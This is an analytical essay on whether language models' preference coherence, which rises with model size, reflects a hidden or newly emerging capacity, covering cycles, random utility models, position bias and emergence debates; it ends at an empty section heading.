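# Does Preference Coherence That Rises with Model Size Reveal a Hidden Capacity or a New One?

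## What coherent preferences are, and two ways of lacking them

Preference coherence is the degree to which a chooser's preferences fit a single ranking. Economists and psychologists have long measured it in people, and researchers now measure it in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Suppose an experimenter offers a small model a pet parrot or a bicycle, then the bicycle or a concert ticket, then the ticket or the parrot. The model picks the parrot over the bicycle, the bicycle over the ticket, and the ticket over the parrot. A larger model faces the same questions and picks the parrot, the bicycle and the parrot, which fits a single ranking. Several studies report that larger models generally choose more consistently. This pattern doesn't explain why the small model's choices were circular. It may have made a mistake on one of the questions, or it may have no ranking of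 the three options.

### Rankings, utilities and gambles

A chooser prefers x to y, written x ≻ y, if it picks x when asked to choose between them. This definition doesn't require the chooser to want or feel anything. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls preferences coherent when they are transitive and complete.

Transitivity means that whoever prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. The small model's answers break this rule by forming a cycle, in which x is preferred to y, y to z, and z to x. The traditional objection to cycles is that they cost money. A person with the small model's preferences who owned the bicycle would pay a little to swap it for the parrot, a little more to swap the parrot for the ticket, and a little more again to swap the ticket for the bicycle, ending up with the same bicycle and less money. Avoiding a cycle on one set of three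 options is weak evidence of transitivity, however. Three questions with two possible answers each allow eight patterns, of which six are rankings and two are cycles, so a chooser that tossed a coin for each answer would look transitive on about three sets out of four. Experimenters therefore sample many such sets and count how often cycles occur.

Completeness requires that, for every pair of options x and y, the chooser prefers x, prefers y, or is indifferent between them. Being indifferent is different from having no view. Someone who is indifferent between a parrot and a bicycle will take the parrot if five dollars come with it, but someone who cannot compare the two may still be unable to choose.

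If a chooser's preferences over a finite list of options are complete and transitive, we can give each option a number with a utility function U, where U(x) > U(y) exactly when the chooser prefers x to y. For the larger model, we could assign 3 to the parrot, 2 to the bicycle and 1 to the ticket. We could also use 100, 7 and 0, because only the order matters. No numbers work for the small model, because the parrot's would have to be higher than the bicycle's, the bicycle's higher than the ticket's, and the ticket's higher than the parrot's.

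A model could have preferences without cycles and still fail a test of expected-utility consistency, which requires valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes. For a lottery L over outcomes o, U(L) = E[U(o)]. Suppose the parrot has a utility of 10, the bicycle 6 and the ticket 0. A coin toss between the parrot and the ticket is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so a consistent chooser takes the bicycle. If the chance of the parrot rises above 60 per cent, the consistent chooser takes the gamble instead; at 70 per cent, for example, the gamble is worth 7. Squaring the three utilities, to 100, 36 and 0, leaves the ranking of the prizes unchanged, but the coin toss is then worth 50, and the consistent chooser prefers it to the bicycle. The test therefore needs utilities with meaningful distances between them, which the experimenter has to estimate from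 something richer than a ranking, such as how often the model picks one option over another.

### How to ask a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It produces an answer by choosing a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process, as Jurafsky and Martin explain in *Large Language Models* (2026). Developers first train the network to predict huge amounts of text, then train it further to follow instructions and give the kind of answers people rate highly.

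Scale means model size, measured by the number of adjustable values (parameters) in the model, together with the amount of text and computation used to train it. Companies often publish neither figure, and many studies use a general test score instead. The usual one is MMLU, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 areas, including law, medicine and computer science. Jurafsky and Martin accept it as a useful proxy for factual knowledge and reasoning, but warn that test questions that appear in the training text will inflate the score. Even without this inflation, a trend plotted against MMLU shows how a result changes with general ability, and model size is only one of the things that raise general ability.

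Experimenters commonly elicit a model's preferences with a forced choice, a question that allows only "A" or "B" as the answer. Mazeika and colleagues describe two states of the world, ask which the model would prefer, and tell it to respond with only the letter. They present each pair in both orders and combine the answers, since a model may lean towards whichever option comes first. A model that always answers "A" then scores fifty-fifty on every pair, which is the right result for a model that ignores the options.

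The format leaves no room for "I cannot compare these", so a model still picks a letter when its ranking has a gap, and researchers have to measure completeness indirectly. Mazeika and colleagues use the average confidence of a model's choices across versions of the same question as a stand-in. They note that a decisive model's preferences might still be arranged at random, so they also look for cycles.

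Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects which letter the model chooses. The network assigns each token a raw score, and the program divides the scores by the temperature, converts them into probabilities and draws the next token from those. If "A" scores 1.2, "B" scores 0.9 and no other token is possible, the model answers "A" about 57 per cent of the time at temperature 1, 65 per cent at 0.5 and 95 per cent at 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the likelier letter approaches 100 per cent, so in principle the same question will always get the same answer if the temperature is low enough.

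In reasoning mode, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each step becomes part of the text it uses to compute the next one. When a forced choice requires the model to give a letter immediately, it has to get from question to answer in a single pass through the network.

### Competence and performance

Linguists had to distinguish a poor answer from a poor ability long before anyone tested machines. In 1965 Noam Chomsky, in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, "the actual use of language in concrete situations". Natural speech is full of false starts and changes of plan. Performance would reflect competence directly only in an idealised speaker, free of memory limits, distraction and error. *Reason and Rationality* (Samuels, Stich and Faucher, 1999) gives an example of the gap: "What what what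 he wanted cost would buy in Germany was amazing." The sentence may well be grammatical by the rules of English, but hardly anyone hears it that way, probably because short-term memory copes badly with nested clauses.

In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen used the same distinction to defend human reasoning. Psychologists had collected many cases of people breaking the rules of logic and probability, and Cohen replied that these could only be errors of performance. Stich's *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985) reconstructs the argument as follows. We justify rules of good reasoning by gathering people's untutored intuitions about particular inferences and looking for the simplest principles that fit most of them. A psychologist who wants to describe the competence behind those intuitions looks for the same kind of principles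 in the same data. The theory of good reasoning and the theory of human competence therefore coincide, so ordinary human competence matches the norm however often people make mistakes in applying it.

Stich objected that people may differ in their reasoning competence as they do in their grammars. If they do, Cohen's method yields several norms and no way to choose among them. Letting each person's competence set that person's norm would license stupid inferences. So would a majority vote, since most people may well ignore regression to the mean and infer badly as a result. Samuels and colleagues make a related point. Two speakers with different grammars speak different languages or dialects, and neither is in error, but it does seem sensible to ask which of two sets of rules for reasoning is better. Reasoning therefore allows for competence errors, which are faults in the rules themselves,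 while grammar does not.

The norms in this debate come mostly from what Edward Stein named the Standard Picture, which holds that being rational means following principles based on logic, probability theory and the like. The normative response is the answer that such a theory prescribes. In *Without Good Reason* (1996), Stein concluded that whether people are rational is a matter for empirical science. A reviewer of the book in Times Higher Education suggested that people might be generally rational yet prone to depart from the norms in specifiable contexts. The forced choice might be such a context for a language model.

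Cohen's argument fails for language models, at least. Nobody derives the theory of rational choice from a small model's intuitions, so we can't assume in advance that a small model with cyclic preferences has a sound underlying competence.

The term "performance" has also covered two different kinds of problem. Chomsky's list of disturbances includes both memory limits and shifts of attention, and Cohen and Stein sometimes count both as performance errors. Psychologists who study differences between individual reasoners separate them. They use "performance error" for a passing, unsystematic lapse in applying an ability one has, such as a moment's inattention, and "computational limitation" for a lasting shortage of processing resources, which causes failures that recur when the task is repeated. The sentence about Germany runs into a computational limitation, because it will still sound like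 gibberish to the same reader after a good night's sleep.

The closest thing a language model has to a lapse is sampling a less probable answer letter at a temperature above zero. At temperature zero, it repeats even an arbitrary answer every time the wording is identical. Such repetition is therefore very little evidence of a coherent preference, and experimenters need to vary the question's order or phrasing to test for one.

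### A hidden capacity or a new one

Chomsky defined competence as knowledge, an awkward term for a neural network. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, do without it. For them performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They describe several ways in which a model can have the competence and still fail:

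- The test may call for a skill beside the one at issue. Asking a model to state which of two sentences is better English, for example, demands more than a grasp of grammar, which an experimenter can check by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the sentences themselves.
- The model may have too little computation available before it must answer.
- Another process inside the network may interfere, as when memorised sums get in the way of a general method for addition that the network has also learned.

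A latent capacity is an ability a system already has but does not use under the test conditions. An emergent capacity is an ability that smaller models lack and larger ones have. Mazeika and colleagues write that coherence "emerges with scale", but the rise they plot in measured coherence can occur whether the capacity is latent or emergent.

Whether an ability is hidden or new depends largely on what counts as the same system. Rewording a question or allowing written steps leaves the network unchanged, so an ability that appears under those changes was arguably already there. Further training alters the network and may build the ability from scratch. Computational limitations can come from the test or from the network. If a model fails because it has only one pass in which to produce a letter, lifting that restriction brings the ability out. If it fails because the network is too small to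 carry out the comparison however much it writes, it lacks the ability for all practical purposes.

It is also easy to claim that a capacity is latent, since one can always suppose that better conditions would have produced a better answer. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) offers a reasonable check on such claims. After a failure, we may still credit a model with a capacity if we have a plausible explanation of the failure that is better than the capacity's absence. For example, a model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" may receive the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters, which would explain the mistake without supposing that the model can't count. Cyclic preferences among a parrot, a bicycle and a ticket would need a different explanation, and someone would have to test it.

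To distinguish the rival explanations, we can ask the small model each of the three questions fifty times in varied wording, and also ask them in reasoning mode. If the cycle was a slip, the majority answers should form a ranking. If it came from too little computation while answering, it should persist across the repetitions but disappear in reasoning mode. If the model has no ranking and no way to form one, neither change should help much, and the written steps may just justify whichever option the wording happened to favour.

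A developer who tests a small model by forced choice, and then uses it for long tasks with plenty of room to write, needs to know whether the model has a latent capacity for coherent preferences or lacks one. If the capacity is latent, the test has understated how consistently the model will favour some outcomes over others in use, and may also misrepresent which ones. If the model lacks the capacity, the cycles in its test choices are a fair sample of how it will choose elsewhere.

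## What a rise with model size can and cannot show

The latent reading of the fall in cycles is that models of every size have a ranking, and larger models make fewer mistakes in applying it. The emergent reading is that smaller models have no ranking for much of what the experimenter asks about.

### One ranking, many cycles

Suppose that the small model does rank the parrot above the bicycle and the bicycle above the ticket, and that each of its answers follows this ranking with probability p, independently of the others. A cycle can then arise in two ways. The model may pick the parrot over the bicycle and the bicycle over the ticket, as its ranking requires, and then pick the ticket over the parrot. The probability of this is p × p × (1 − p). Or it may pick the bicycle over the parrot and the ticket over the bicycle, both against its ranking, and then the parrot over the ticket. The probability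 of that is (1 − p) × (1 − p) × p. The total is

p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p).

Suppose a model follows a fixed ranking in each pairwise choice with probability p. At p = 0.5, its choices among three options form a cycle 25 per cent of the time, as often as random choices would. The rate falls to 9 per cent at p = 0.9 and about 1 per cent at p = 0.99. The largest models tested by Mazeika and colleagues formed cycles in fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets. The smallest and largest models could therefore have the same ranking, and the entire fall could come from larger models following it more reliably.

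It is unrealistic to use the same p for every pair, because a chooser usually finds it easier to tell its best option from its worst than to separate neighbours. Mazeika and colleagues allow for this with a random utility model, in which each option's value varies from one choice to the next and the higher value wins. They draw the value of an option x from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), so that

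P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The square root is the amount of noise in the comparison. Give the parrot, the bicycle and the ticket means of 3, 2 and 1, and set the noise at 4. The model then chooses correctly between neighbours 60 per cent of the time and forms cycles 22 per cent of the time. If the noise falls to 1, cycles fall to 4 per cent, and if it falls to 0.5, they almost disappear, at about 0.05 per cent. The means stay at 3, 2 and 1 throughout.

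A capacity that grows from nothing can produce the same figures. If a model ranks some sets of three without error and answers every comparison in the rest at random, with equal odds, its cycle rate is 25 per cent of the share of sets it cannot rank.

| Cycle rate | If the model ranks everything but makes errors: chance that an answer follows the ranking | If the model makes no errors but ranks only some sets: share of sets it ranks |
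|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 0% |
| 21% | 70% | 16% |
| 9% | 90% | 64% |
| 1% | 99% | 96% |

These models can have the same average cycle rate but differ in which sets produce cycles. A model with a complete ranking that makes errors may produce a cycle on any set now and then, while a model with a partial ranking produces cycles a quarter of the time on some sets and never on the others. An experimenter has to ask about each set more than once to see the difference.

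Counting cycles is also a poor way to detect a weak ranking. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the cycle rate only from 25 to 24 per cent, and an experimenter would need about 7,500 sets of three for that gap to reach two standard errors, a common rough threshold for ruling out chance. By the same standard, repeating a single question a hundred times would be enough to tell 60 per cent from 50. If p is exactly 0.5, more repetitions do not help, because a model with a hidden ranking gives the same pattern of answers as a model with none. To find a difference, an experimenter would have to change the conditions of the test or examine the network's internal states.

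### The model that always answers "A"

A model's answers can also fail to reflect its ranking because it favours one answer letter. A model that always answers "A" scores fifty-fifty on every pair once experimenters average over both orders. If they then sample a preference for each pair from those frequencies, a quarter of the sets of three options will form cycles on average. They would get the same figures from an indifferent model as from one with a ranking that its bias towards "A" overrode.

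Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, show that this happens in practice. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas with no rule to settle them, and collected 40 one-letter answers per dilemma from each model, swapping the labels for half. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" 20 times out of 20 in each order, so it chose each option exactly 50 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash favoured the same letter in both orders on all 18 dilemmas. An indifferent model would do so on about a third of them by chance, so a few such items prove little, but chance is unlikely to explain all 18.

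When Won and colleagues retested DeepSeek through a different connection with reasoning on, the share of dilemmas in which it always chose the same letter fell from 100 to 22 per cent. Their index of how firmly a model favours one option, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.06 to 0.63. They treat the lower figure as a failed measurement but do not regard the higher one as the model's true disposition. For Opus, the index rose from 0.34 to 0.66 when only the access software changed, with reasoning off both times. Comparisons between models of different sizes can therefore reflect differences in how the researchers accessed each model.

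Most models are less extreme, but even a partial tendency to answer by position affects the cycle rate. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), models chose between pairs of texts, and the order of presentation decided between 8 and 84 per cent of the items, depending on the run, with a median of 40 per cent. If a model has a perfect ranking but answers by position on 40 per cent of pairs, its choices will follow the ranking 80 per cent of the time on average, because half of the answers by position agree with it by chance. The formula then gives a cycle rate of 16 per cent. The rate would be about 4 per cent with a position share of 8 per cent, and about 24 per cent with a share of 84 per cent. If larger models answer by position less often, that alone could produce a steep fall in cycles.

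### Sudden curves and smooth ones

Much of the earlier argument about whether scale creates abilities concerned how performance changes as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) surveyed dozens of abilities that had appeared only in larger models. Performance typically stayed near chance as model size increased, then rose sharply. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and similar sums until they reached 13 billion parameters, while Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. On MMLU, models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than chance. Wei and colleagues warned that such thresholds were not fixed, since better training data might lower them.

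Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the sharp rise in accuracy came from the scoring. If a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability q, and an answer counts only if all L digits are right, accuracy is roughly q to the power L, though the digits are not quite independent, as this assumes. Steady improvement on single digits therefore looks like a sudden improvement on whole sums. For a five-digit answer, raising q from 0.5 to 0.7 increases accuracy from 3 to 17 per cent, and raising it to 0.9 increases accuracy to 59 per cent.

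Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the same outputs showed smooth improvement with model size. When they still counted wrong answers but used many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, they found that two scoring methods accounted for more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the correct option has the highest probability. With two options, the second score jumps from 0 to 1 as that probability passes 0.5.

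Wei and colleagues had already conceded that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual gains, and they found that small models' predictions were improving on six tasks while their scores stayed flat. They thought this explanation was incomplete, and later work partly supports them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced right-or-wrong scoring on MMLU and a second multiple-choice test with the probability of the correct option, and with a continuous measure of error. Performance still turned upward when the model's error in predicting its training text fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also objects to how Schaeffer and colleagues decided which curves counted as sudden. Scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent from four models would not meet Schaeffer and colleagues' threshold, though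 most people would call the last step a jump.

Tests of preference can be distorted in the same way. If an experimenter records only the more probable letter, a shift in one letter's probability from 49 to 51 per cent reverses the recorded preference. Scores that require a whole series of answers to be consistent, such as the strict monotonicity used in some studies of reasoning mode, are all-or-nothing, like exact match. Five options make ten pairs. A model that follows its ranking on 90 per cent of answers will follow it on all ten pairs about 35 per cent of the time, while a model that follows its ranking on 99 per cent of answers will do so about 90 per cent of the time.

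A sudden jump in a test score can be real without showing that a model has gained the ability the test is named after. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a model with half a billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values in 80 different ways, and trained each version on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, the results split into two groups. One scored near zero because it could not answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored at least 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. The split persisted under a continuous measure. All 80 versions had started with the same lower layers, so the groups differed largely in whether they had learned to answer with a letter. A forced choice between a parrot and a bicycle also requires that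 skill, so a jump in measured coherence might come from learning it.

Smooth curves are no better evidence for a latent capacity. Schaeffer and colleagues were arguing about whether abilities appear sharply and unpredictably, and an ability that grows steadily from nothing is still one that the smallest models lacked. An average can also rise smoothly while every individual case changes suddenly, as in the table above, where the model ranks 16, then 64, then 96 per cent of sets.

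Zhao and colleagues trained small networks on addition, using hundreds of random starting points at each size, and tested them on longer sums than those in training. Most runs either learned the general method or failed, and the share that succeeded rose gradually with size. The first successes appeared in networks with three layers, or with two attention heads (units that select which earlier tokens to draw on) in each layer, but the typical run succeeded only at larger sizes. A small model may therefore lack an ability that another model of the same size has. Comparisons across commercial models usually include only one training run at each size, so they can't detect this difference.

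Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied the Pythia models, which come with copies saved throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts at each size. On a task that involved repeating a sequence, the larger models learned earlier on average, and some of the smaller ones never learned. Baherwani and colleagues then took the last copy that failed and replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 of its heads with those from the first copy that succeeded. This recovered most of the difference in performance between the two copies.

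The failing copy evidently had much of the necessary machinery. On balance, the capacity still looks new, because the missing attention patterns came from a later copy and nothing suggests that rewording the prompt would have supplied them. The experiment compares neighbouring points in one model's training, so it doesn't show that small models in general can almost do what large ones can.

### Whether a model's failures are failures of competence

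The latent reading assumes that a language model can have a competence that its answers fail to express. The linguist Roni Katzir denied this in 2023, writing that when models fail "it is their competence that is at fault". Hu and Levy (2023) quote and dispute this passage in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. People who misread a sentence often recover if they read it again, but Katzir thought that more time and resources would not help a model. Hu and Levy take his argument to be that the network's weights and the preceding text completely determine the probabilities of the next word, and that the network computes those probabilities every time it runs. On this view, nothing like tiredness or a crowded memory can come between a model's knowledge and its answer.

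Hu and Levy replied that the answer depends on which probabilities the experimenter examines. The experimenter can directly compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" after the words "The keys to the cabinet", or quote those words in a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next. A model might pass the direct test and fail the prompted one, because the prompt also requires it to report on its own predictions.

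Hu and Levy compared direct measurement of a model's probabilities with three styles of prompt, using six models and four tasks. The tasks ranged from predicting the last word of a sentence to picking the more grammatical of two sentences. Direct measurement nearly always did at least as well as prompting. The exceptions included the smallest model on word prediction. The two methods agreed less as the prompt moved further from plain word prediction. Hu and Levy suggest treating the information in a model's probabilities for whole sentences as its competence, and its answers to prompts as performance.

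Katzir is right that the input fixes the probabilities, but the direct and prompted tests give the same network different inputs. Failing with one input is weak evidence that it would fail with all of them. Competence as Millière and Rathkopf define it doesn't require a separate memory or attention that might break down.

Hu and Levy's method is hard to apply to preferences, however. It can test grammar without asking the model a question, because a grammatical sentence should be more probable than an ungrammatical one that differs from it by a single word. But "You receive a pet parrot" may be more probable than "You receive a bicycle" simply because of what people write about, not because the model prefers the parrot. The nearest equivalent is to ask the usual question and read the probabilities of "A" and "B" instead of sampling a letter. This removes sampling noise. If a model gives 57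 per cent to the option its ranking favours, its choices will form cycles about 25 per cent of the time when the experimenter samples them, and never when the experimenter always takes the more probable letter. The model must still understand the question and express its preference as a letter, though, and the small lean towards one option may come from the wording.

Millière and Rathkopf use experiments to support their wider case that obstacles can hide a competence. To show how extra task demands can do this, they cite a comparison in which people outperformed language models on sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions and practice, but the models had not. After being given a few worked examples, the models matched or outperformed the people.

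An example of a limit on computation comes from Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can repeat an internal calculation a variable number of times before it produces a word. It had to complete a sentence about someone making lamps from glow sticks in jars, who "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". With a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and with more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Nobody had retrained it between the two answers or let it write anything down, so this is a counterexample to the claim that more computation never helps.

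Interference is subtler because the network already contains a method that works. The small networks that memorised sums had also formed a general method for modular addition, a kind of clock arithmetic, but their scores on new sums recovered only when further training removed the memorised answers. A habit of answering "A" might similarly interfere with a ranking, but that would need separate evidence.

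All this makes a hidden competence possible, but leaves open whether small models have one for preferences. Millière and Rathkopf say that success and failure are both defeasible evidence, since a model can succeed without the relevant competence or fail despite having it. Even a consistent failure can be misleading. *Deflating Deflationism* gives the example of people who judge that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. Psychologists don't conclude that these people can't judge combined probabilities, only that they use a different method in some settings. A small model that repeats the same cycle of preferences might likewise have a better method that it doesn't use in that setting, or it might have no better method.

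### What each reading predicts

The latent and emergent readings agree on the falling curve, so we need evidence on which they differ. There are at least four kinds.

If small models have a latent capacity for coherent preferences, their coherence should rise when experimenters make the test easier without changing the network, for instance by giving examples, correcting for position or allowing written steps. If the capacity is emergent, these changes should do little for small models. Neither result would be conclusive. Written steps might help a model invent a ranking on the spot, which would make its choices coherent within one conversation but different in the next. A small model might also have the capacity but show no improvement because it can't reason well enough to use the help. Wei and colleagues reported that in the models of their time, asking for written steps improved reasoning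 only from around 100 billion parameters upwards.

On the latent reading, a small model's choices should look like a large model's with more random error, so any preference cycles should vary when experimenters repeat the questions. On the emergent reading, some sets of options should have no stable majority preference, or the order should change with the wording. A good fit to one ordering plus noise supports the latent reading only if the choices also depart from fifty-fifty in a consistent direction, because a random utility model with enough noise will fit coin tosses perfectly. A poor fit doesn't refute every version of the latent reading, since a computational limitation would cause the same errors to recur. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that one ordering is the right model at any size.

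If the capacity is latent, brief training on consistent choices among foods, for example, should make a small model more consistent about jobs and holidays too. If training has to build the capacity, it should take many more examples, and the improvement should be limited to similar choices. But there is no clear point at which training stops drawing out a capacity and starts building one. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) reports that training models on a specific task moved the point where performance starts to climb towards weaker models, both on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. More training data moved it further. How well the improvement spreads to untrained options is therefore probably a more useful measure than how much training it takes.

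Researchers look for a hidden ranking with a linear probe, a simple formula that they fit to the network's internal activity to predict how much the model values an option. If the capacity is latent in a small model, a probe should find a more consistent ranking than the model's answers show, whereas if the capacity emerges only in larger models, the probe should find little beyond what is in the small model's answers. When a probe is trained on the model's own choices, a small model's choices may be too noisy to learn from, and a weak result would then be little evidence about what the network contains. Even a strong result doesn't establish that the model uses the ranking, because, as Millière and Rathkopf warn, researchers can decode information from a network that the network itself does not use. To find out whether a ranking affects the model's choices, an experimenter has to alter the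 internal activity that carries it and see whether the choices change.

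## Comparisons of preference coherence across models

Most evidence that coherence rises with scale comes from giving many models the same questions and plotting the results against the models' general ability. The best-known comparison is by Mazeika and colleagues, and later researchers have mostly copied its method or disputed its conclusions.

### The 500 outcomes and the fitted utilities

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some are personal ("You receive a kayak"), and others concern the whole world, such as a 10 per cent fall in poverty or a devastating asteroid impact. They report testing 5 proprietary models and 18 open ones, whose parameters anyone can download, though their appendix lists 28 open models. All are chat models, and they range from half a billion to 405 billion parameters. In most experiments, they asked a model each question ten times at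 temperature 1.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about. The program begins with a random selection of pairs, then concentrates on pairs whose estimated values are close and on outcomes that have appeared in few questions. It uses the answers to estimate the random utility model described earlier, known as a Thurstonian model after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. The program adjusts every outcome's average value and variance, a thousand numbers in all, until the predicted choice frequencies match the observed ones as closely as possible.

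The fitted utilities always predict a preference for the option with the higher average utility, so they get at least one choice wrong in any cycle. Mazeika and colleagues therefore use the fit to test coherence. They check how often it predicts the more frequent choice on pairs left out of the fitting, and this accuracy rises steadily with scale.

### Fewer cycles and firmer choices

As MMLU scores rise, cycles become rarer and models become more decisive, choosing the same option more reliably when a question is repeated or its options are reordered. The two trends are not independent. Mazeika and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for how they calculate cycles, but it contains only robustness checks. A caption mentions cycles in "sampled preferences", which suggests that they draw one answer for each pair from the observed frequencies.

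If so, we can work out how decisiveness enters the cycle rate. Go round three options in one direction, and write the frequency with which the model picks the first of each pair over the next as ½ + a, ½ + b and ½ + c. The probability of a cycle, in either direction, is

(½ + a)(½ + b)(½ + c) + (½ − a)(½ − b)(½ − c) = ¼ + ab + bc + ca.

If a model compares three options in pairs and makes its usual choice in each pair 75 per cent of the time, its answers form a cycle 19 per cent of the time when the usual choices fit a ranking, and 44 per cent of the time when the usual choices themselves form a cycle. If the direction of each preference is instead random, the average rate is 25 per cent however strong the preferences are, the same as for random answers.

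Decisiveness alone therefore can't explain a rate below 1 per cent. Each large model's preferences must also be compatible with one another. But a rate that low requires firm choices too, so growing decisiveness may account for part of the fall. Counting cycles among each model's usual choices would help separate the effects of decisiveness and compatibility, but Mazeika and colleagues don't report that count.

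Some of the consistency may also be built in by the fitting procedure. An optional last step fills in pairs the model wasn't asked about with confident predictions from the fitted utilities, and the paper doesn't specify whether the count of cycles included those predictions.

The accuracy of the utility fit also depends on how decisive the model is. Suppose a model picks the parrot over the bicycle 55 per cent of the time. The bicycle will win a majority in about a quarter of samples of twenty answers, and the fit will then look wrong even if it matches the model's true ranking.

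### Gambles, means to ends and open questions

Mazeika and colleagues tested expected-utility consistency with two kinds of lottery. A standard lottery states its probabilities, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and a 50 per cent chance of nothing. An implicit lottery leaves them out, such as a Democrat winning the presidency in 2028, where the possible outcomes are the individual candidates. For each lottery, they compared the utility fitted to the model's choices with the probability-weighted average utility of its possible outcomes. The gap between the two shrinks with scale for both kinds of lottery. For implicit lotteries, the gap has a correlation of −0.676 with MMLU scores, which therefore account for a little under half of its variation between models.

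Some of that relationship probably reflects knowledge. Consistent preferences about a Democratic victory require knowledge of which Democrats might win, and MMLU tests that kind of knowledge. Noisy choices also make the estimated utilities less accurate, which widens the gap for models that choose less consistently.

In a third test, Mazeika and colleagues examined whether models value some states as means to others. They built 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two final ones. For example, one starting state might lead to the good final state 70 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. Larger models' utilities for the starting states more closely matched the expected value of the final states. The match was poor when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for instance by having hard work reduce the chance of promotion. This suggests that the models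 draw on what they know about how the world usually works, which is hard to explain as a general habit of answering consistently.

The researchers also asked open questions, which listed no options, such as which painting to save from a fire in a Boston museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Early critics objected that the study had shown only that answers to simple questions agree with one another, not that a model acts to maximise utility. Defenders pointed to the open questions, but the critics answered that a model responding to these is still stating a preference, and that a proper test would measure what it does when its actions have consequences. I think the critics are right about maximisation, though agreement between two ways of asking is still evidence of a stable ranking.

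Later work supports some of their caution. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities to seven models' choices with high accuracy, but found no reliable effect when they tried to use those preferences to improve the models' work. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues asked models to estimate a person's preferences numerically. To be consistent, the difference between what the person would pay for two items should match the payment that would make a swap acceptable. They concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. Because these judgments are about someone else's preferences, they are only indirect evidence against the claim that models have coherent preferences of their own.

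### Where larger models depart further from the standard theory

As models get larger, their preferences can become more coherent in one respect and less coherent in another. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of 1 to 60 months, and estimated how fast each model discounts future money. In standard theory, one should discount exponentially, multiplying the value by the same factor for every month of delay. As model size increased, the exponential curve fitted worse and a hyperbolic curve fitted better.

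Hyperbolic discounting leads to changes of mind. Suppose a chooser values a sum A after t months at A/(1 + 0.1t). Offered $1,000 now or $1,070 in a month, it takes the $1,000, because it values the later sum at only about $973. If both payments are delayed by another year, their values become about $455 and $465, so it prefers to wait for the larger sum. After the year has passed, it will want to switch back to the $1,000. Exponential discounters never reverse their choices like this. Mazeika and colleagues instead stress that the hyperbolic form gives the distant future more weight. They measured choices from a single date, so they didn't observe any reversals directly, and they left out models whose answers produced no consistent curve. A hyperbolic discounter's preferences can still be transitive at any one moment, so this result is compatible with the fall in preference cycles.

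Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found a similar pattern with classic questions from psychology. In one question, the chooser starts with $1,000 and picks between a sure $500 more and an even chance of another $1,000. In a paired question, the chooser starts with $2,000 and picks between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both choices are between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the sure gain in the first and gamble in the second, which violates expected-utility theory. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 of their trials, so their choices were consistent across trials but not with the theory.

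Across twelve models released between 2022 and 2024, the larger models gave fewer rational answers to the six questions about preferences. Claude 3 Haiku gave mostly rational answers to three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus to none. Human-like answers rose correspondingly, but the rise was statistically significant only between generations of models, not with size alone. The larger models did better on ten questions about beliefs, so they weren't simply worse at reasoning. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have taught the models people's attitudes to risk, but they didn't test this. If so, the larger models may be reproducing human choices more faithfully, and those choices are only partly coherent.

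### A replication with consequences

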